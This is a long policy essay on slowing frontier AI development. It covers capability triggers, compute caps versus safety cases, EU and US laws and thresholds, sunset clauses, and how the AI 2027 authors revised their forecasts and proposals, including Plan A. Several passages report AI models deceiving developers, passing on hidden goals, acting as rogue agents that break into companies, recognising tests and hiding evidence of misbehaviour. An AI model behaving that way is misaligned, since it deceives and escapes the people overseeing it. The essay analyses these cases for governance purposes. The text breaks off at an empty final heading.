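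Capability triggers don't help if the people in charge decide not to act on them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise someone might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. The post argues that AI models have since met, or nearly met, every condition in such a promise, and nobody paused. This is a reason to worry that people will ignore triggers, but it is fairly weak evidence about real ones, because nobody had actually made the promise.

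Companies' promises to pause have had mixed results. In August 2026 Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause and quoting their own commitments. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of AI that reached a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had applied that label to its model Astra a few days before the letter. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, and Mowshowitz credits it with consciously slowing its work. But it was not interested in a long pause, and Altman still intended to release Astra soon. The trigger changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI still decided for itself how much safety was enough, a decision that a law could give to someone else.

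### Compute caps or safety cases

Supporters of pacing disagree about what should happen once a trigger is reached, and about whether to wait for one at all. Under a compute cap, a company may use only a fixed share of its computing power to make AI more capable. Under a safety-case rule, a company must stop until it convinces outside examiners that a model will not cause serious harm or escape control.

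The AI Futures Project's original post favored safety cases as the ideal. A cap with a constant percentage gains most of its time early, when AI is less capable, but extra time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A safety-case rule also rewards companies for finding better solutions than going slowly. If a company catches a model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor, the company should withdraw the model and fix the problem, which a cap wouldn't require.

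Westover, writing on the same group's blog in November, argues that safety cases are the wrong method for now. Examiners who block only dangerous models wait until the last moment to act, and they ignore the risk that someone steals a company's methods before it builds anything dangerous. The more serious objection is that nobody knows how to show that a very capable model is safe. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its prediction partly on how much easier it is to reach an 80% chance that a model isn't scheming against its developers than to become very confident of it. Because the evidence is so ambiguous and so much money is at stake, Westover expects examiners to approve dangerous models, or to treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

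Caps are easier to apply equally, but auditors have to decide which research makes AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the supplements to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that robust audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and says that ideally both would be used. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later.

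Safety research may not have to take its computing power from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can also take it from customers. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research reduced it by less than one additional percentage point. However, the model limits how long a regulator may delay each new capability, so it can't show what a much longer slowdown would achieve.

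The date of AGI matters a good deal here because a 15% cap is a tolerable emergency measure for a year, but over eighteen years it would have many of the drawbacks of a pause. Some versions would also tighten automatically. One of Westover's suggestions is to limit the computing power used for AI research to 10% of what companies have at the end of 2026. If companies' total computing power doubled every year, the limit would be 0.04% of it after eight years. Another suggestion is to forbid using models made after January 2026 for AI research, which would leave researchers in 2040 with models fourteen years old.

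Safety cases should improve with time, because researchers could spend the wait learning how to assess risk. Westover wants them to do that while a cap or a six-month waiting period is in force. On a long timeline, a government could keep the waiting period as a standing rule and impose the cap only at a capability trigger. It would then lift the cap only if given a convincing safety case. If examiners still could not judge safety cases when the trigger was reached, the cap would stay, so companies would have a strong reason to fund the missing research beforehand.

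## Dates, compute thresholds and expiry clauses in AI laws

Most AI laws written so far take effect on fixed dates and don't depend on measurements of what AI can do. They usually apply to a model if its training used more than a stated amount of computing power, called a compute threshold. Some also let officials change the threshold or require them to review the law every few years. A few proposals contain a sunset clause, which ends a provision on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. These provisions affect whether a law passed in 2025 will still cover the right companies in 2038.

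### The European timetable

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, has since postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI. This category covers AI used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, and AI that keeps regulated products, such as medical devices, safe.

| Duties | Original start | Present start |
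|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban on AI for making sexual images of people without consent from December 2, 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2, 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
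| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the old high-risk deadlines. Legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

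Postponing the August 2026 deadline makes little difference to preparations for AGI, because the dates for the rules on the most capable models did not change. It does show how firm a calendar deadline is. No company could have delayed the deadline by doing badly on a test or hiding a model, but the legislators who set it took only eight months from the European Commission's proposal to move it.

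A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program released in November 2027 could in principle still be exempt in 2038. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for ten years, but the makers of some medical devices might. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

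### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU added the rules for general-purpose models late, when it scrambled to modify its draft to address generative AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", defined mainly as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since capability is hard to measure, the act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it is just as capable.

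The definition should remain useful, because in 2038 it will refer to the best models of 2038. It would work less well if progress stopped, because more companies would catch up with the leaders and become subject to the extra duties even though AI had become no more dangerous.

The number needs more maintenance, and the Commission can change it. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically for further five-year periods. Unless Parliament or the Council opposes an extension, the Commission will still have the power in 2038.

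The act also requires the Commission to review the list of banned uses every year and to report on the whole act by August 2029, then every four years. These reports can recommend changes, but legislators can ignore them.

### Thresholds in the state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Unlike the European Commission, California officials can only recommend changes to its definitions. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, and its audits begin a year later.

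A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations becomes outdated as better algorithms let companies reach the same ability with less computing power. At the rate Carlsmith uses, what took 10^26 operations in January 2026 will take about 10^25 in January 2028. Even if the trend then slows, the threshold will be far out of date well before 2038. It also doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering, and some models do much better with more of it.

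How much harm this does depends on the law's purpose. New dangers will probably appear first in the largest training runs, so a high threshold remains a reasonable way to find the leading companies. But if legislators want to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a threshold from 2025 will eventually miss nearly all of them.

Cheaper computing power has the opposite effect. At $2 an hour for each chip, 10^26 operations cost very roughly $140 million. If that cost halved every two and a half years, it would be about $5 million in 2038, and many ordinary companies could exceed the threshold.

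California's revenue test would protect most of them from the heaviest duties. Inflation would lower its real value only slowly. At 2.5% a year, $500 million in 2038 would be worth about $370 million in today's money. The test's main weakness, at any date, is that a company can build a powerful model before it earns much. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act was an attempt to deal with this. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it combined the 10^26 threshold with tests of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

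### SB 1047 and DeepSeek's training costs

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee frontier models. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, while the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

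Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Less than three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. It reported that the model was comparable to leading American models such as GPT-4o and cost $5.576 million to train.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers less than many news stories implied. It is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and it leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Comparing it with the whole budget of an American AI company is therefore misleading. But SB 1047 also counted only the market price of the computing power used for training, so the figure can fairly be compared with the bill's threshold. Training V3 cost less than 6% of that threshold and took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations,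 which was also below the EU's threshold.

The cost threshold would have been a permanent obstacle to updating the law. A model had to exceed both the cost and compute thresholds to be covered, so the law would not have covered V3 however far the agency lowered the compute threshold. The inflation adjustment would also have raised the cost threshold while the price of computing power was falling.

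This doesn't prove that the law should have covered V3. The model was not clearly ahead of those American companies had already released, and legislators had set a high threshold to reassure startups. The mistake was to leave no way to lower the threshold if a cheap model proved dangerous. That became a practical concern in less than three months, so a law needs a way to change its numbers even on a short timeline.

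### Three federal proposals

Congress now has three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ most in how much the government would do itself. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to examine models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test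 models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them.

The table assumes that the president signs each proposal on July 1, 2027.

| Proposal | In 2028 | In 2038, if AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More information about models, and a power to block the worst | Little burden, unless the evaluations have become a formality |
| MONITOR Act | A check on public releases, if the regulator is ready | Every advanced model still waits for approval |
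| SAFE AI Act | Emergency orders to halt a model, but little else | Strong powers over the pace of AI research, under a president nobody can predict |

The SAFE AI Act would be the strongest of the three and the slowest to start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later, on January 1, 2029 under these assumptions. At the present rate, AI time horizons would grow about 32-fold in those 18 months. IFP notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. If they are right, the emergency orders would be the only part of the law in force when that happened.

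If AGI takes until 2045, a delay of 18 months is unimportant and probably helpful, because it would give the government time to hire evaluators. The harder question is how later governments would use the law. CAISI could limit the growth of models' capabilities or the resources companies put into new models, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That power might prevent a catastrophe in 2028, but a president could use it in 2038 to favor one company over another, though the sponsors promise due process and a law "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

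The draft's liability rule depends much less on the date. Developers would have to pay for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Courts could apply the rule to any kind of AI, and companies whose models harmed nobody would pay no damages. Like other rules that make companies pay after harm occurs, it offers no protection against extinction.

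The MONITOR Act would impose a larger ongoing burden, since each new model would need approval however slowly AI was improving. It could also miss an important danger in 2028, because approval before release does little about models that a company keeps for its own research, and those might be the most dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would be the least burdensome over eighteen years, but it would offer the least protection if AGI came in two years.

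All three would leave much for the regulator to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticizes a proposed federal framework for AI, warns that there is no agreed way to evaluate self-improvement or loss of control. It compares the problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after the law passed, the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report, although Congress had set a 2025 deadline for the final rule.

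### When a date is better than a trigger

The usual argument for a calendar deadline is that companies know what to expect. A deadline also takes very little judgment to enforce. For example, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Officials can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by then, but they would have to argue for much longer about whether its best model had reached a set level of ability.

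A start date in a law is an implicit forecast of when the rule will be needed. A ban on fully automated AI research that began in 2030 would be too late on the shortest timelines to AGI. On a long timeline, it might begin a decade before any company could fully automate that research. The early start would be harmless if the regulator defined the research narrowly, but a broad definition would restrict other research in the meantime.

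Fixed dates therefore suit duties that cost little or take a long time to prepare, such as publishing safety plans, hiring evaluators or setting up a reporting office. A country loses little if these start five years too early. It would lose much more by restricting research too early, so those restrictions should depend on evidence of what AI can do, even though that is hard to measure.

### Triggers with a backstop date

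A law can also combine a condition with a fixed date, as the EU nearly did. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting the rules for high-risk AI once the necessary standards and guidance were available. After the Commission confirmed that they were ready, companies would have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring and twelve months for AI in regulated products, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Without that confirmation, the rules would have started on December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second.

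Legislators dropped the trigger, which could have started the rules early once the standards were ready, and kept only the two final dates. This gave companies certainty. If the trigger had stayed and the standards had been ready on January 1, 2027, the hiring rules could have begun that July, five months sooner.

The Commission's trigger depended on whether regulators were ready, but a trigger based on AI's abilities could work the same way. Suppose outside audits became compulsory when a model reached a time horizon of 160 hours, or on January 1, 2030 at the latest. At the present rate of progress, a model would reach that horizon in 2027. If the horizon doubled only every two years, the audits would start on the 2030 date, two years before a model reached 160 hours. On the earlier high estimate of $100 million a year, those two years of audits would cost companies $200 million.

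The backstop would also give companies less reason to cheat on the tests, because hiding a model's abilities would only delay the audits until 2030. This is a good design for audits but a bad one for a pause or a cap on AI research. A backstop would impose those restrictions on a date guessed years earlier, even if AI had hardly improved, and the country would suffer most of the drawbacks of a standing pause.

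### Sunset clauses

An expiry date limits the damage if a law turns out to be unnecessary. It can also end a law that is still needed, because renewal takes a majority and some of Congress's time. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, US security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

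In the earlier invented example, the disclosure law cost 1 unit a year and was worth 50 when AGI arrived, for a net value of 32 after eighteen years. If the law expired every three years and each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, it would have to survive five votes, and the chance that it was still in force when AGI arrived would be 33%. Its expected net value would fall to about 5.

A sunset clause does more good in a law that causes large losses. The standing pause lost 800 over eighteen years. If it expired every three years, with a 30% chance of renewal each time, it would lose about 430. At an 80% chance, it would lose almost 780, so a sunset clause gives little protection against a bad law that Congress keeps renewing out of habit.

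Some AI proposals include temporary limits on regulation itself. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the ban could have overridden all three state frontier laws. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) had proposed a similar three-year "national learning period", combined with transparency rules for frontier AI.

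A three-year ban on state AI laws is much easier to defend than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025. If AGI is far away, the states would regain their powers long before it arrived. But a ban from 2027 to 2030 would cover the years that people with short timelines worry about most. For them, it is acceptable only if the federal rules that replace the state laws are at least as strong and start immediately.

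A better sunset clause would depend on a review of what AI can do. For a cheap measure such as incident reporting, Congress could have the law expire in 2033 only if independent reviewers found that AI was still below a stated level of ability and that the reports had not been useful. If the reviewers never finished, the law would continue, much as the Commission's power over the 10^25 threshold does. Opponents of the law would then have a reason to fund the review instead of denying it money.

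A pause, a cap on research or an emergency power should end on its expiry date unless the reviewers find that the danger remains and Congress votes to continue the restriction. Automatic expiry could end a necessary pause at a bad moment, so the review should start at least a year before that date. The reviewers should not work for the agency that enforces the restriction, since its staff might lose their jobs if they found it unnecessary. The reviewers would also need the freedom to choose new tests, because they may learn very little about the AI of 2038 from a 2027 benchmark.

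## How the authors of the 2027 scenarios changed their proposals

People who propose AI laws can revise their views faster than legislatures can amend those laws. The *AI 2027* team lengthened its forecasts during 2025, then shortened them three times in 2026. Over the same period, it went from recommending nothing to calling for a pause in AI research. It began work on its most demanding proposal while its forecasts were getting longer, even though expecting AGI later might seem to call for milder measures.

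In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. In 2024, before the scenario came out, he publicly asked AI companies to be more open about the risks of their work and to let employees warn others about them. Both requests make sense whenever AGI arrives.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, carried a disclaimer that it recommended nothing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says the writers spent some time trying to write a safer version of the slowdown ending, in which people would survive even if a pause of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic. In the ending they published, the leading company has only a few months to spare, and its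 safety work happens to succeed. So the group may have recommended nothing in 2025 partly because it had no plan it thought would work.

### Forecasts and proposals by date

The dates in the table are hard to compare because they are for different milestones. The group expects an Automated Coder first, then a superhuman AI researcher, then AGI.

| Date | Milestone and forecast | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
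| April 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027, in the scenario | None |
| November 2025 | AGI: medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor on transparency, audits and government expertise |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Nothing new |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Nothing new |
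| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research: end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | Plan A, a US-China deal that delays superintelligence to 2040 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Four ways for the United States to pace its own companies |
| September 2026 | Full automation of AI research: 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | More transparency, and less computing power for AI research |
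| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (all) | A pause or substantial pacing, then an international agreement |
| December 2026 | No new forecast | Pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate |

Kokotajlo was forecasting the automation of coding in August and of the whole research process in September, so the one-year difference between his two forecast dates doesn't mean that he pushed back his forecast.

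### Why the forecasts moved

The date in the scenario's title was already slightly out of date at publication. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast was about 2027. That forecast had since moved somewhat later, but shifting the story's events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

The writers moved their AGI forecasts to even later dates during 2025. When Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded the scenario, they found that AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025.

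Newspapers made the change in forecasts look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted on January 27, 2026, corrected articles in the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers. Some had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's new median was 2030, three years after the old most likely year of 2027, but the most likely year had moved by only one year, to 2028. Several also mistook the default forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

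In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone about six months closer. A good part of the change therefore came from Kokotajlo's judgment of one model, and the rest from measured trends. The group's medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier.

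For the August update, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled the speed of coding and that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubled every five months. He put Automated Coder at a 20-fold speedup. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The group expects the growth to accelerate somewhat, and Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier, in November 2027.

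The three forecasters disagreed much more about the chance of a long wait. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder ended in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070. Lifland, one of the main writers of *AI 2027*, therefore saw a one-in-ten chance in August 2026 that companies would need human programmers for another 44 years, even if they developed AI as fast as they could.

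The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, is another detailed story about the future, but its writers call this one "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to the post introducing the plan (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

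Neither country has to trust the other, because each can inspect the other's AI chips. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped with the new scenario, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centers, which are hard to hide. The project estimates that they would find 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these to licensed data centers that auditors from both countries could inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

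The governments then set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, keep that AI in secure data centers and have it work on alignment. They allow superintelligence only after that research has succeeded, even if it takes longer than expected.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview in which Kokotajlo gives the plan's four principles:

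- Buy time, so that AI improves every year but never explosively.
- Publish all AI research, so that outsiders can check whether a company's methods are safe and what values it gives its AI.
- Spread AI widely, and let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep the process reversible, so that if the deal collapses nobody is in a better position to race than before it.

The world would keep building data centers during the slowdown, so if the deal failed, a new race could start with 10 or 100 times as much computing power as the old one. To preserve reversibility, Kokotajlo proposes that data centers built after the deal be destroyed if it breaks down. The scenario's name for this threat is mutually assured compute destruction.

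Plan A's supporters put the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. According to Axios' *First look*, he thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### From a treaty to a pause at home

In the scenario, the treaty comes before serious domestic regulation. Within a month, the AI Futures Project proposed the reverse order. Employees of AI companies published their letter about pacing in late July, and on August 5 the project suggested that the United States might start with its own companies, using one or more of the four pacing options. Its members had spent most of a week on the proposals and called them tentative.

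They argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and might steal American methods. In the July interview, Kokotajlo likewise favored regulating at home first and then inviting China to match the rules. He also wanted the government to track chips, protect whistleblowers, hire more AI experts, and either enforce the chip export controls properly or repeal them. Most of these are among the cheaper policies that would be useful if AGI arrives in the 2030s or later.

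Kokotajlo presented a short version of this agenda to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, and that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, favored making developers pay for damage their systems cause. Kokotajlo made two requests in his five-minute talk, neither of them for a treaty.

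One proposal was for much more transparency. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents involving groups of rogue agents, and had given it only six days on the premises. He warned that misbehavior is getting harder to detect from outside a model, because AI systems increasingly recognize tests, their written reasoning reveals less, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

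He also asked the government to move computing power away from AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of theirs for it, and he suggested a share such as 10%. That limit would set a company back further if its computing power grew more slowly. If the total doubled every year, a 10% share would match the amount the company now uses for research after a little over two years, and the company would stay about that far behind its old path for as long as the limit lasted. If the total doubled only every three years, as it might during a long wait for AGI, the lag would be about seven years.

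On December 1 Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. The government should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S, an international shutdown of advanced AI development. American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

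### Whether later dates led to milder proposals

For the most part, the group did not ask for less when its forecasts lengthened. When it released Plan A in July 2026, Kokotajlo still expected the automation of AI research more than a year later than it happens in *AI 2027*, yet he was asking for far more. The group had spent most of its time on Plan A since about the middle of 2025, including the months when its forecasts were longest.

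Two entries in the table support the guess less than they seem to. The mild statement that three of the writers signed in November 2025, when their forecasts were long, contained only policies that Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept, so it wasn't the group's full agenda. A year later, when its forecasts were much shorter, the group called for an immediate pause, but in August it had already included a temporary pause among its options and said that the government could require pacing with almost no preparation. The November 2026 evidence changed how urgently the group wanted a pause more than the kind of policy it wanted.

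Between April and December, AI models broke into outside companies, more than a thousand AI employees asked for help with pacing, and several chief executives endorsed the idea. Any of these events might have made strong proposals seem more realistic, so the timing alone can't show what caused the changes. The group's stated reasons are more informative. There are three kinds, and a later AGI date would affect each differently.

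The AI Futures Project would like to see something like Plan A soon because it doesn't know how much time remains and thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. This reason would be much weaker if everyone knew that AGI was twenty years away.

The slowdown has to be long because alignment is difficult. Kokotajlo argues in the interview that a misaligned AI might behave well until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't simply test a system, fix the failures and continue. They might have to stop several times and retrain with a different design. He thinks a decade of research by people alone probably wouldn't be enough, though a few more years might be if trustworthy AI systems did much of the work. Lifland disagrees with Amodei, who in Lifland's reading thinks the risk could become very small with little help from other countries. If the research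 takes many years, the American lead over China is too short, so the United States needs a treaty.

The risk of concentrated power is a separate reason that would remain even if alignment were easy. If one company had the only superintelligent AI, a handful of people, or perhaps one person, would have enormous power over everyone else. Plan A's open research and its invitation to competitors are largely meant to prevent this.

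The arguments about alignment and power would apply equally to AGI in 2045. A later forecast would give the group a reason to start the slowdown later, but not to shorten it. Good evidence that alignment was nearly solved would be a far stronger case for softening the proposals, because it would remove the main reason for waiting a decade.

### Plan A if progress is slow

Progress could be slow because AGI is far away, or because it comes soon but changes the world gradually. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't especially worried about catastrophe expect AGI within a few years but think it will take much longer to transform the physical world. Cotra suggests measuring how gradual the change would be by asking how many years' worth of technical progress would happen in each calendar year once AI could do all of scientists' intellectual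 work. Governments would have time to adapt without a treaty if the answer were two or three, but a hundred could overwhelm them even if AGI arrived in 2045.

Alexander admits that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is on course only for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, but adds that the plan wouldn't matter much either way in that case. A reader of Astral Codex Ten disagreed because the slowdown would then delay useful inventions for no reason and weaken the best tool against other dangers. Another thought the plan was probably adaptable but wanted more attention given to a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls. A third answered that ordinary competition could concentrate power or push people out of important decisions even without superintelligence.

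Alexander is right about one part of the plan, the ceiling on ability, which does little harm while nobody can reach it, like the long-run caps discussed earlier. Inspections would also be fairly cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that the equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. If the world spent $500 billion a year on data centers, that would be $0.5–5 billion a year, or $9–90 billion over eighteen years, much less than the income a long pause on training could cost.

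Other parts would become more of a burden. Companies would have to publish everything about their research except the model weights, so competitors could copy any discovery almost at once. This might be acceptable for a few years before superintelligence, but over eighteen years it could discourage companies from doing expensive research at all. Customers would still benefit from the competition.

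The threat to destroy data centers would grow most of all. If the world's computing power doubled every two years, then ten years after the deal about 97% of it would be in data centers built since. By then hospitals, banks and power grids might depend on them. If AI was still far from dangerous, an unrelated quarrel between the two governments could cause a disaster that the treaty had made possible.

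The deal might also not last. Alexander argues that Plan A can't take fifty years, because arms control agreements collapse. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He also argues for haste because a secret project using the hidden 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after a little more than a decade, and because better technology would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. If AGI turned out to be much harder than the group expects, the secret project and the small groups would probably need longer too, but the treaty would face political threats just as soon. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive four American presidential elections by 2045, and the hardest part of the work would still be ahead.

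This favors carrying out the parts of Plan A at different times. Governments could build the monitoring equipment, count chips and agree on draft terms now, since these take years and cost comparatively little. They could leave the compulsory publication of research and the threat to data centers until AI reached a stated level of ability. The group would object that a treaty takes time to negotiate and that AI might reach that level with only a few months' warning. That objection is decisive under the group's own November forecast, because AI would reach that level almost immediately. For someone who thinks AGI has a substantial chance of arriving in the 2040s, a signed agreement whose burdensome duties start later seems a better hedge than putting all of Plan A into force in 2029.

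### Aschenbrenner since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" and then founded a fund of the same name, which invests in companies that stand to profit from AI. That suggests he still expects rapid progress, but it is weak evidence of what he thinks governments should do.

Aschenbrenner doesn't seem to have published a revised policy agenda. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) lists ideas for further research, including Aschenbrenner's plan among several rivals to the group's own, and links to the original 2024 manuscript. Larsen says that nobody has publicly worked through any of these rivals as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. That criticism is fair for Aschenbrenner's government AGI project, because he left open what the project would do if its AI proved hard to align or if AGI didn't arrive on time.

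Aschenbrenner's case is further evidence that a forecast doesn't determine a policy. He and the *AI 2027* writers predicted similar dates for AGI and feared Chinese theft, but he wanted the United States to stay ahead, while they came to favor open research and a deal that lets China catch up. They disagree about how hard alignment is and whether anyone can safely win the race, and neither question would be resolved if AGI arrived in 2045 instead.

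## Whether a missed forecast discredits later warnings

The *AI 2027* writers lengthened their forecasts in 2025 and returned to 2027 in November 2026. If 2027 passes without AGI, many people may conclude that everyone who warned about AI was wrong. Like the villagers who stopped listening to the boy who cried wolf, they might then ignore a later warning that was right. The argument has four steps:

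- People remember the year a forecaster names and forget the uncertainty around it.
- When that year passes quietly, they trust the forecaster less.
- They also lose trust in other people who warn about AI.
- When the danger is real, governments act too late or not at all.

Some people who worry about AI were already making this argument in 2023, after prominent scientists and company heads publicly warned of human extinction. They feared that the warnings would look silly by 2028, just as the most dangerous period was beginning. Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would laugh at the warnings. But if people benefit from impressive AI for years and see no catastrophe, they could become more likely to dismiss the warnings.

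People seem to remember the year a forecast names and forget the uncertainty. Ord writes in the Forethought essay that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but that most people treat it as the date from which they may complain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post for the scenario, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which few people remember. When the writers published longer timelines, newspapers treated the change as a postponement, as in the Irish Examiner's headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

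### Tornado warnings

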